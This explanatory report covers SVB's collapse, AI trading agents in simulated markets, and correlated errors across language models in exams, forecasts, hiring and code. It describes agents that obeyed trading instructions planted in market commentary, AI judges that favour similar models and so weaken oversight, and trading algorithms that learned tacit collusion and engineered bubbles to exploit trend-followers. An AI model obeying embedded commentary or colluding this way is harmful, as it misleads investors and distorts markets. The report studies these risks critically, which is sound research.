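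SVB mainly lacked people with the authority to force a change. Its model showed the excessive risk for years, and the breaches of risk limits reached the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept left out economic value of equity (EVE) and covered only how a gradual fall in interest rates would affect income. Internal auditors had reported faults in the interest-rate models since December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed.

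SVB's risk managers were also not independent or competent enough. The financial risk group cooperated with the business more than it challenged it. The bank and its supervisors had judged the chief risk officer too inexperienced for a large bank. That officer left in April 2022, the month of the model change, and the bank searched for a replacement until December.

Supervisors had the authority that SVB's auditors lacked, but did not use it in time. Examiners saw the EVE breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but never made them a formal finding. In January 2022, SVB discussed with them its plan to lengthen the assumed duration of its deposits. When it later showed them serious gaps in how it managed interest-rate risk, they recorded no concern. They considered a full examination of this risk for 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023, and the bank failed before it could take place.

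### Why only one of the banks failed

JPMorgan's $6.2 billion loss was about 3% of its shareholders' equity, and the bank still earned a record $21.3 billion in 2012, so its depositors had no reason to leave. By late 2022, SVB's unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity exceeded its equity, according to the FDIC's filing. SVB could ignore those losses in its accounts only as long as it did not have to sell the bonds.

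About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, compared with an average of 41% at other large US banks, excluding the very largest, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, almost three times the bank's capital, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Requests for another $100 billion followed on 10 March, and the state regulator closed the bank that morning.

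Many of these customers shared the same investors and followed the same social media, so they reacted to the same warnings within hours. A study of how long the average deposit stays cannot show how likely depositors are to withdraw at the same time. Better data on individual accounts might therefore not have revealed the error in the 12-year assumption.

SVB would probably have failed even without the model change. The bank had broken its limits for years without reducing its risk, so it might well have done nothing in 2022 even if the measure had stayed high. But the change removed a reason to act while the bank could still have kept its hedges.

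SVB's failure spread because depositors elsewhere began to doubt their own banks, even though SVB's model had misled no other bank. Regulators closed Signature Bank in New York two days after SVB failed. Fearing a general run, the authorities guaranteed the uninsured deposits at both banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* attributed the danger more to contagion, the risk that runs might spread, than to direct financial links between banks. In May 2023 the FDIC estimated that SVB's failure would cost the deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

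## AI trading agents in simulated markets

Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew their money together partly because they had all read the same warnings. AI agents that manage money might also react together to the same information, and much faster. Market data can't yet show whether they do, because outsiders don't know which traders rely on which algorithms, as Goldstein points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026). Researchers have therefore built artificial markets and put AI agents in them.

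Two experiments with AI trading agents produced results that seem to conflict. In one, agents that read misleading news pushed the price further from the asset's true value than traders who bought and sold at random did. In the other, agents followed the crowd less often than human professionals did.

### How similarly seven language models trade

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied large language models, the text-trained models behind chatbots, in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Co-author Andrew Lo also co-wrote the studies of August 2007.

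They split each order into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's true value and its price, and so pushes the price towards the value. The non-corrective part is everything else. If a(i,t) is agent i's order in round t and G(t−1) is the gap in the previous round, then

a(i,t) = λ(i) × G(t−1) + r(i,t)

where λ(i) is the slope from a regression of the agent's orders on the gap, and r(i,t) is the non-corrective part. Suppose an agent with λ = 1.5 sees a share that is worth $120 and trades at $100. The corrective part of its order is 1.5 × 20 = 30 shares. If it buys 36, the other six are non-corrective. Perhaps the price has been rising, or analysts are enthusiastic.

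As with the banks' errors in the earlier formula, adding agents averages out the non-corrective parts only to the extent that they are uncorrelated.

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five answers. They then removed the corrective part and calculated how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

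The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, whether capability was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Capability and a shared developer together accounted for 58% of the variation between pairs when using MMLU-Pro and 48% when using Elo scores. Having the same developer made no statistically significant difference.

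The variance of one model's non-corrective orders was 0.021, and averaging across any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. Averaging many different models therefore reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones would.

### What the panel can and cannot establish

The regression treats the 21 pairs as 21 separate pieces of evidence, but they come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. If one weak model behaved oddly and every pair of the other six agreed equally, the correlation would still appear to rise with capability. The reported p-values of about 0.001 or less are therefore too low.

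The finding about developers is weaker still. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although the text mentions seven. Whichever model is left out, only three of the 21 pairs share a developer. Ross and colleagues infer that using more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures, but three pairs are too few to rule out a substantial effect of sharing a developer.

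Correlation between models can also rise without making the market riskier. Suppose every model has the same shared response, with a variance of 1, plus an erratic part of its own. If the erratic part has a variance of 3 in weak models, their correlation is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If it has a variance of 1 in strong models, their correlation is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The correlation doubles only because the strong models are less erratic, and the shared response, which averaging can't remove, still has a variance of 1.

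Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on both the correlation and the variance. They give the irreducible variance only for the whole panel, so they have not shown the increase with capability that the paper's title suggests.

The non-corrective part isn't necessarily an error either. Two models that both buy slightly more when analysts are optimistic will be correlated in this part, even if the analysts are usually right. The panel is good evidence that models from different developers respond similarly to the same information, but weaker evidence that they make the same mistakes.

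### Accurate and misleading information in one market

Ross and colleagues then let AI agents trade a single asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Agents saw the current and recent prices, their cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The rest of the market consisted of noise traders, who bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the difference between buying and selling.

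When the agents had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as they made up more of the market. The models that traded most aggressively on the gap between price and value left the smallest errors, as the table shows. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since the agents received an estimate of the true value in every round.

In another experiment, every agent also read eight market comments each round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the misleading version, all eight said the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on the lower figure.

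| Model | λ | Remaining price error with accurate information | Orders in the right direction, misleading commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (Flash Lite, then Flash) | 1.51 | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 42% |

The two right-hand columns describe markets in which every trader except the market maker was an AI agent. With neutral commentary, all three models always traded in the right direction. With misleading commentary, the average price error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only noise traders. Volatility also rose, though less for Sonnet than for the other two models.

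Much of this follows from the instruction. When the true value is 120, an agent that cuts its estimate by 25–30% arrives at 84–90, so it sells at a price of 100 when it should buy. If every agent obeyed, the price would settle 25–30% below the true value. The experiment therefore tests whether agents obey instructions that arrive with their news at least as much as it tests their judgement. Obeying such instructions is a weakness, since anyone who can publish commentary could exploit it. But the size of the error depends on what the researchers wrote in the commentary, so it doesn't predict how wrong a real market would be.

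Each simulated market also contained only copies of one AI model, all reading the same text, which guaranteed that they would behave alike. Ross and colleagues did not run a market with models from several developers, so they did not test whether the correlation they measured in the panel would cause such a failure. They also ran each condition of the commentary experiment only three times.

In theory, mixing models should help with only part of the problem. Ross and colleagues divide the non-corrective part into a component shared within a model family, one shared by all agents and one specific to each agent. If these have variances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation is 0.6 between two agents from the same family and 0.3 between two from different families. Adding families dilutes the family component but not the one all agents share.

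In the simulated market, the second component came mainly from the starting portfolios, not the news. All the agents began with the same cash and holdings, so they reached their limits at similar times. Firms with identical Value-at-Risk limits have the same problem.

A real market would also have other assets, and investors with different information who could profit by buying what the misled agents sold. Their buying might shrink the error. But if those investors had borrowed heavily, as in August 2007, losses might force them to sell before that happened.

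### AI agents that ignored the crowd

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino's 2009 laboratory study of herding, replacing its 32 London finance professionals with AI agents. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

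In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns to buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. Each trader gets a private signal, either white, which suggests a value of 100, or blue, which suggests 0. The signal is right 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier trades. A computerised market maker starts with a price of 50 and adjusts it after every trade. Before each trade, all participants state what they would do with either signal, so the researchers can see whether each participant's choice depends on the signal.

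Herding here means ignoring one's own signal to follow the majority of earlier trades. Whether herding is profitable depends on what the market maker believes about traders' signals. In the version with certain news, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal, so the price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, and traders always do best to follow their own signals. In the version with uncertain news, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that anyone has a signal, so the price moves too slowly. After several purchases, the asset can be worth more than its price even to a trader with a bad signal, which makes herding profitable.

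| Decision | Humans, certain news | AI, certain news | Humans, uncertain news | AI, uncertain news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed both signals | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one signal, otherwise did not trade | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Made the same trade with either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Did not trade with either signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
| Traded against both signals | 3% | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |

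The AI agents never herded. When they made the same trade regardless of which signal they received, they always traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles.

The agents' written reasons show that this wasn't always good judgement. In nearly two thirds of cases, they estimated the asset's value from their own signal alone, which gives 70 for white and 30 for blue. One agent wanted to buy at 15.52 even with a blue signal, because 30 is more than 15.52. But with certain news, a price of 15.52 means that the earlier trades put the chance of a value of 100 at 15.52%. With a blue signal, the expected value is

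100 × (0.3 × 0.1552) / (0.3 × 0.1552 + 0.7 × 0.8448) = 7.3

so the agent would lose about eight on average. With uncertain news, herding would have been the best choice in 37% of decisions, and the agents missed every one of these opportunities.

The models behind these averages also differed widely. With certain news, Llama 3 followed both signals in 98% of its decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only 37%. The prompt named the university laboratory where the original study took place, so the models might have recognised a published experiment from their training data.

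### When herding returned

Hansen and Lee could make the agents herd by telling them when herding was profitable. In the version with uncertain news, agents given this guidance followed the crowd in 47% of decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 did so in 75%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 40% and Nova Pro in none. The average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

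The guidance is unrealistic, because no real trader is told that herding is optimal. But an investment firm would probably train or instruct its agents to make as much money as possible. The lack of herding in the main experiment may therefore be more typical of general-purpose chatbots than of the agents that firms would use.

The researchers also changed the colours of the signals. With green for good news and red for bad, the results were much as before, but some herding returned when they reversed the colours. Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd, even when this was unprofitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, was hardly affected.

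Other changes made little difference. The agents still didn't herd when the researchers gave them human personalities, changed the payoffs or extended the uncertain-news version from eight rounds to 20.

### Why both results can hold

Agents can make the same trade without copying one another. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, while Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same commentary. An agent that relies on the information it receives will seem to act independently in the first study and to be following the others in the second.

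Suppose 101 agents each follow a signal that is right 70% of the time. If their signals are independent, the chance that most of the agents trade in the wrong direction is below one in 10,000. If they all receive the same signal, the chance is 30%. The agents behave the same way in both cases, and neither case involves herding as Hansen and Lee define it.

Their own data fit this explanation. With uncertain news, three of the four models bought on every white signal and sold on every blue one, so agents based on those models would all have made the same trade if they had received the same signal. The reversed colours led every copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to misread the signal in the same way, which is a correlated failure within one model.

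AI could thus reduce one cause of bubbles and strengthen another. It matters a great deal whether firms give their agents private research or the same newsfeeds. Hansen and Lee leave the risk from shared models for other researchers to study.

### What makes AI-managed portfolios sell together

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026), an independent researcher, separated the effect of shared opinions from that of shared selling rules by simulating a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. The agents follow equations rather than using language models, with correlations partly based on the measurements by Ross and colleagues. They trade 20 large US shares whose underlying returns come from actual data for 1990–2022.

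Each agent forms a view of every share, and agents from the same provider form more similar views. Risk rules then adjust the client's portfolio every day. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target. Thirty percent cut their holdings by half when the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves, which leads to more trading.

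Kohli measured how much the agents' own trading lowered the share index in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with traditional automated advisers, which had the same views but reviewed each client only once a month. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so a supervisor who tracked only volatility would have missed the risk.

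Having fewer AI providers did not make these falls worse. When providers had the market shares of today's consumer chatbots, the agents' views amounted to only about two independent opinions. But an agent that thinks one stock is better than another buys the first and sells the second, which has little effect on the index. The risk rules, by contrast, make agents sell all their stocks at once. The table shows how various remedies changed the falls when agents managed 5% of the market.

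| Remedy | Change in the fall | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% | ±5 |
| Much more personalised views | +6% | ±3 |
| Large random variations in agents' views | +12% | ±4 |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | ±6 |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% | ±6 |
| Cap on agents' total trading after a surge | −35% | ±4 |
| The last three together | −63% | ±4 |

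Combining the three remedies had no measurable cost to clients. The cap took effect on 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% when used with the other two.

The best remedy depended on the selling rule. Varying the settings worked well for rules based on volatility (−65%) but had no clear effect on rules based on losses (−8%, with a margin of ±12). Slower trading worked better for loss-based rules (−34%). Kohli argues that varying the settings had no clear effect on these rules because clients' different portfolios already spread out the loss thresholds. The flash crash suggests another possible reason, that staggered limits can trigger one another.

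The number of providers mattered much more when one of them failed. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The index fell by 1.05% when this affected only the largest provider, with about 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. When it affected every provider, the index fell by about 1.2–1.3% however many there were. This matches the reasoning of Ross and colleagues that more providers can't protect a market from information that misleads them all.

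Kohli also added the agents to simulations of past crises. When they managed 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. With the three remedies, they deepened it by 2.5 points, but the margin of error was slightly larger than that, so the true effect could be zero. In the 2008 simulation, the agents made the market's low slightly less deep because they sold early and bought again before the market reached it.

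These results depend on Kohli's assumptions. He chose how many agents follow selling rules, so the simulation is not evidence of how common such rules will be. He also assumed that agents' views are mostly about individual shares. If many models concluded at once that clients should leave the stock market altogether, shared views could cause a general fall, as the false pessimism did. And if language models decided when to reduce risk, instead of following a separate rule, the distinction between a shared model and a shared selling rule would largely disappear.

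The simulation also has no professional traders who anticipate the agents' sales. Such traders could soften a fall by buying, or deepen it by selling before the agents do. The finding that selling rules can matter more than opinions is plausible and agrees with what happened in 1987, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

### Algorithms that learn not to compete

The agents discussed so far act alike because they share information or rules. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that trading algorithms can also learn to act together because doing so is profitable.

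Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and each share they buy raises the price by $1. If both pursue their own immediate profit, each buys four. The price rises by $8, so each earns $4 a share, or $16 in total. If each buys only three, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18. But a trader who expects the other to buy three can earn $20.25 by buying 4.5, which leaves the other with $13.50. It is therefore hard for both to keep buying only three, and people usually need some kind of agreement to do it.

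Dou and colleagues simulated a more complex version of this market with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The algorithm keeps a table with the estimated value of each action in each situation. After every trade it updates the entry it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + discounted value of the next situation)

The weight α determines how quickly the algorithm discounts older results. The algorithm usually chooses the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes tries others at random, less often over time. Although the algorithms could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate, they earned more than they would have by competing.

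When there was little random trading, prices clearly showed when someone had traded too much, so the algorithms learned to hold back as long as the price stayed near its expected level and to trade aggressively for a time if it moved too far. The threat of lower profits kept them all from trading too much.

When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a cautious strategy always earns 18, while an aggressive one earns 60 or −20 with equal probability, an average of 20. Ignoring the value of future situations, suppose also that the algorithm starts with correct estimates and gives each new result a weight, α, of 0.5. After one bad result, its estimate for the aggressive strategy falls to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−20) = 0. It then switches to the cautious strategy and may never correct the estimate. A lucky result causes no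 such lasting error, because the algorithm keeps using the aggressive strategy and later results correct the estimate. With α = 0.01, one bad result would lower the estimate only to 19.6, and the algorithm would keep using the aggressive strategy.

Dou and colleagues call these two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Goldstein reports that the algorithms colluded when random trading was low or high, but not when it was moderate. Both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

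Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement. The objection is fair as to language and perhaps law, but the other investors lose money either way. Goldstein sees the lack of an agreement as a reason for concern, because regulators usually look for evidence of communication or intent and would find none here.

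*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, studies algorithms that can plan ahead. Some investors in its simulated market follow trends, buying because the price has risen, and the paper reports that the algorithms learned to exploit them. After good news, the algorithms together push the price above the asset's value. The trend-followers then buy, and the algorithms sell to them before the price falls back. This is difficult to coordinate because each algorithm can gain by abandoning the plan once the bubble is large, and because it is hard to punish an algorithm for failing to help create a bubble. The algorithms still learned to coordinate when there was enough trend-following.

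Collusion makes prices respond too little to information. These bubbles make them respond too much and are the more serious threat to stability, particularly if the trend-followers have borrowed to invest.

The algorithms in the collusion experiments were all identical, including their learning settings. Dou and colleagues believe that this makes collusion easier but isn't essential, and that a more advanced algorithm could break up the kind that arises from faulty learning. They describe their work as a proof of concept, not a measurement of real markets. Goldstein goes further, arguing that the results are credible because an algorithm, unlike a person, doesn't know whether it is in an experiment. But real markets still differ from simulated ones, because competitors enter, change their methods and look for predictable behaviour to exploit.

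### Project Logos and the models in use now

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on *Project Logos* (2026), a simulation that could fill some of these gaps. Kohli's agents chose among many assets but were not language models, and the language models that Ross and colleagues studied traded only one asset. The project will put language models in charge of investment portfolios and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. It will study how the models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to limits, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. The project was still under way when BIS last updated its description in June 2026, and the description gave no results.

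The existing experiments used models well behind the best available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Hansen and Lee's models date from 2024 and early 2025. Ross and colleagues used newer ones, but most were small, cheap versions, and the strongest was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Q-learning is decades old and works very differently from a language model.

If correlation keeps rising with capability, today's models would trade more alike than those in the panel, but this extrapolates beyond the models tested. Better models may also be harder to mislead, though the evidence is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet coped best with the reversed colours, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction least often under misleading commentary. Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the two experiments with current models, putting models from several developers in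 the same market and using commentary that doesn't tell them how to trade.

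## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

In the trading experiments, language models from different developers reacted similarly to the same information, but a similar reaction isn't necessarily a mistake. Researchers can better test for shared mistakes with exam questions, forecasts and computer programs, because they can check which answers were wrong. The results matter wherever there is an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many institutions rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that behave alike.

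### Three lenders and one good applicant

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of the applicants who would repay a loan. If their errors are independent, all three reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of these applicants. If they share one model, they all reject the same 10%. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants who would repay and who each apply to all three lenders.

| Wrongful rejections per applicant | Applicants, independent errors | Applicants, one shared model |
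|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |
| Total rejections | 300 | 300 |

The average number of wrongful rejections is the same, but the shared model concentrates them on 100 people who can't get a loan anywhere.

Independent errors also let more applicants who will default get a loan. If each of three lenders wrongly accepts 10% of these applicants, 27% of them get a loan from at least one lender when the errors are independent, compared with 10% when the lenders share a model.

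Lenders with separate models can still fall between these extremes. Suppose 10% of good applicants are hard to judge, perhaps because they are self-employed. Each lender rejects 55% of this group and 5% of everyone else, which still averages 10%. Even if the lenders err independently on any given applicant, all three reject

0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 1.7%

of good applicants. That is 17 times as many as in the independent case, and almost all of them are from the hard group.

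### How a better algorithm can leave employers worse off

Institutions usually adopt a shared algorithm because it is more accurate than what they had. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that adopting such an algorithm can leave employers worse off as a group, even under normal conditions.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a vendor's algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

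Suppose one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two add almost nothing. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the evaluators and by 0.46 for the algorithm. An evaluator then ranks the outstanding candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring that candidate.

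| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.0% | 43.7% |

A firm improves its chance of hiring the outstanding candidate by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both will use it. Each then has a 43.7% chance, compared with 44.2% if both had kept their evaluators. When the algorithm wrongly ranks the outstanding candidate last, neither firm hires that person, whereas a second evaluator might have spotted the error.

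The general proof has four steps:

1. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as an evaluator. If the other firm uses the algorithm, a firm does better with its own evaluator. When it hires second, it usually gets its evaluator's favourite instead of the algorithm's second choice.
2. Make the algorithm gradually more accurate. At some point the gain in accuracy exactly offsets the loss of independence, and the firm has no preference.
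3. At that point, the firm would still be better off if both firms used evaluators, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind.
4. Improve the algorithm very slightly. Both firms now prefer it, but both still do worse than they would with two evaluators.

The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice. This always holds in the Mallows model but not in some others. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

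The loss also tends to be small, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than the evaluators. In one example, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires. In another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

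### Does monoculture shut more people out?

Raghavan has since become one of the sceptics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm does not necessarily leave more people without work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten remain jobless no matter how the firms rank them. Using different algorithms changes who those ten are. A candidate can miss out even if every algorithm ranks them second, as long as each firm has a different favourite.

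Sharing one algorithm isn't necessarily worse for disadvantaged groups than using a mixture. A single algorithm is certain to exclude a whole group if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, whereas a mixture may not. But if none is that biased, a single algorithm can't exclude a whole group, and a mixture still could by chance.

The three lenders are a different case. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people when each firm takes everyone above a fixed score. Lending often fits that description better than hiring does, because a bank can usually fund one more good loan, while an employer has a set number of posts.

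Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring with 20 language models that rated real résumés against real job descriptions. When 20 firms used various models and each interviewed its top-rated quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable.

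When each firm had one post to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more if all the firms used the same model, because the top applicants could choose among several offers. But the firms were then less likely to hire the best applicants. The firms did best with the latest models from several developers, which were more accurate than randomly chosen models but also more correlated.

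Hedden and Raghavan do accept an informational argument for diversity. Several equally good algorithms can together use more information than one, and some may select unfamiliar kinds of candidates that a single algorithm might always reject. Combining them into one algorithm could work at least as well, but it is unclear whether competing firms could do this in practice.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

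Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore used exam results for more than 350 models to look at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one test with four options per question, pairs among the 71 models that took it chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a harder test with up to ten options, pairs among 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

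Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that counts right answers too:

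similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. If both are right on 80% of four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, their similarity is about 0.28. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option. By this measure too, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

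Shared mistakes are a problem when one AI model grades another, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks a wrong answer as right. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers and found that the judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

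Sometimes models appear to make the same mistake because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample apparently got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and flaws in the test caused some of that agreement.

### Forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the earlier formula, averaging three forecasts with this correlation reduces the error variance by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

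However, even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors by this measure. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 70% chance, both are off by 30 points when it happens and by 70 points when it doesn't. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters, but the human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. All three models also overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared mistake.

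Spiro found no evidence that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters after the launch of ChatGPT. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The people on this forecasting site were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have faced the same question about separate teams writing the same program. A majority vote among the programs should correct one team's errors, provided the others don't fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 written by students at two universities. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain.

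Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment by giving AI coding agents the original specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed an initial test, and the researchers ran each of these on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

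The most common mistake was in geometry. The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Agents from several developers made this mistake, in all three programming languages. OpenAI's Codex wrote 11 programs that passed the initial test, and none of them failed on any input.

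Majority voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. In nearly a third of the groups, at least two of the three programs failed on some of the same inputs, so the vote went wrong on those inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the chance of passing every test from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference, and no combination of models beat the best single model.

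Contrary to the two exam studies, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The results may conflict because the exam studies compared the models' actual answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that two programs both failed. Weaker models' programs often shared simple faults, such as running too slowly, that the strongest models avoided.

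Shared errors also weaken code review when AI both writes and checks the code. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the chance that a flaw gets past the reviewer as

flaw rate × miss rate + covariance of the two across tasks

Suppose the writer introduces a flaw in 10% of tasks and the reviewer would miss 20% of flaws planted at random. If these errors are independent, 2% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. But suppose a fifth of tasks are hard for both, with a flaw rate of 40% and a miss rate of 60%, and the other tasks have rates of 2.5% and 10%. The averages are unchanged, but 5% of tasks end with an undetected flaw, and the reviewer misses half of the writer's flaws. Ghanem proposes measuring this gap by comparing how often a reviewer misses the writer's flaws with how often it misses flaws from other sources.

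### Shared training or hard questions?

Unrelated models can make the same errors on hard questions. Suppose a four-option question has one tempting wrong option that attracts 75% of wrong answers, while the other two attract 12.5% each. Two unrelated models that both get the question wrong would then choose the same wrong option 59% of the time, almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found.

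*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same two exams with a baseline that allows for this. The baseline uses estimates of how difficult each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was, as well as the models' accuracy. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

This does not show that the models err independently, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, their shared errors make the question look hard, and their agreement no longer looks unusual. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, the correlation between the models seemed to vanish. It reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible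 baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, and they could not tell whether the agreement on these exams came from hard questions or shared blind spots.

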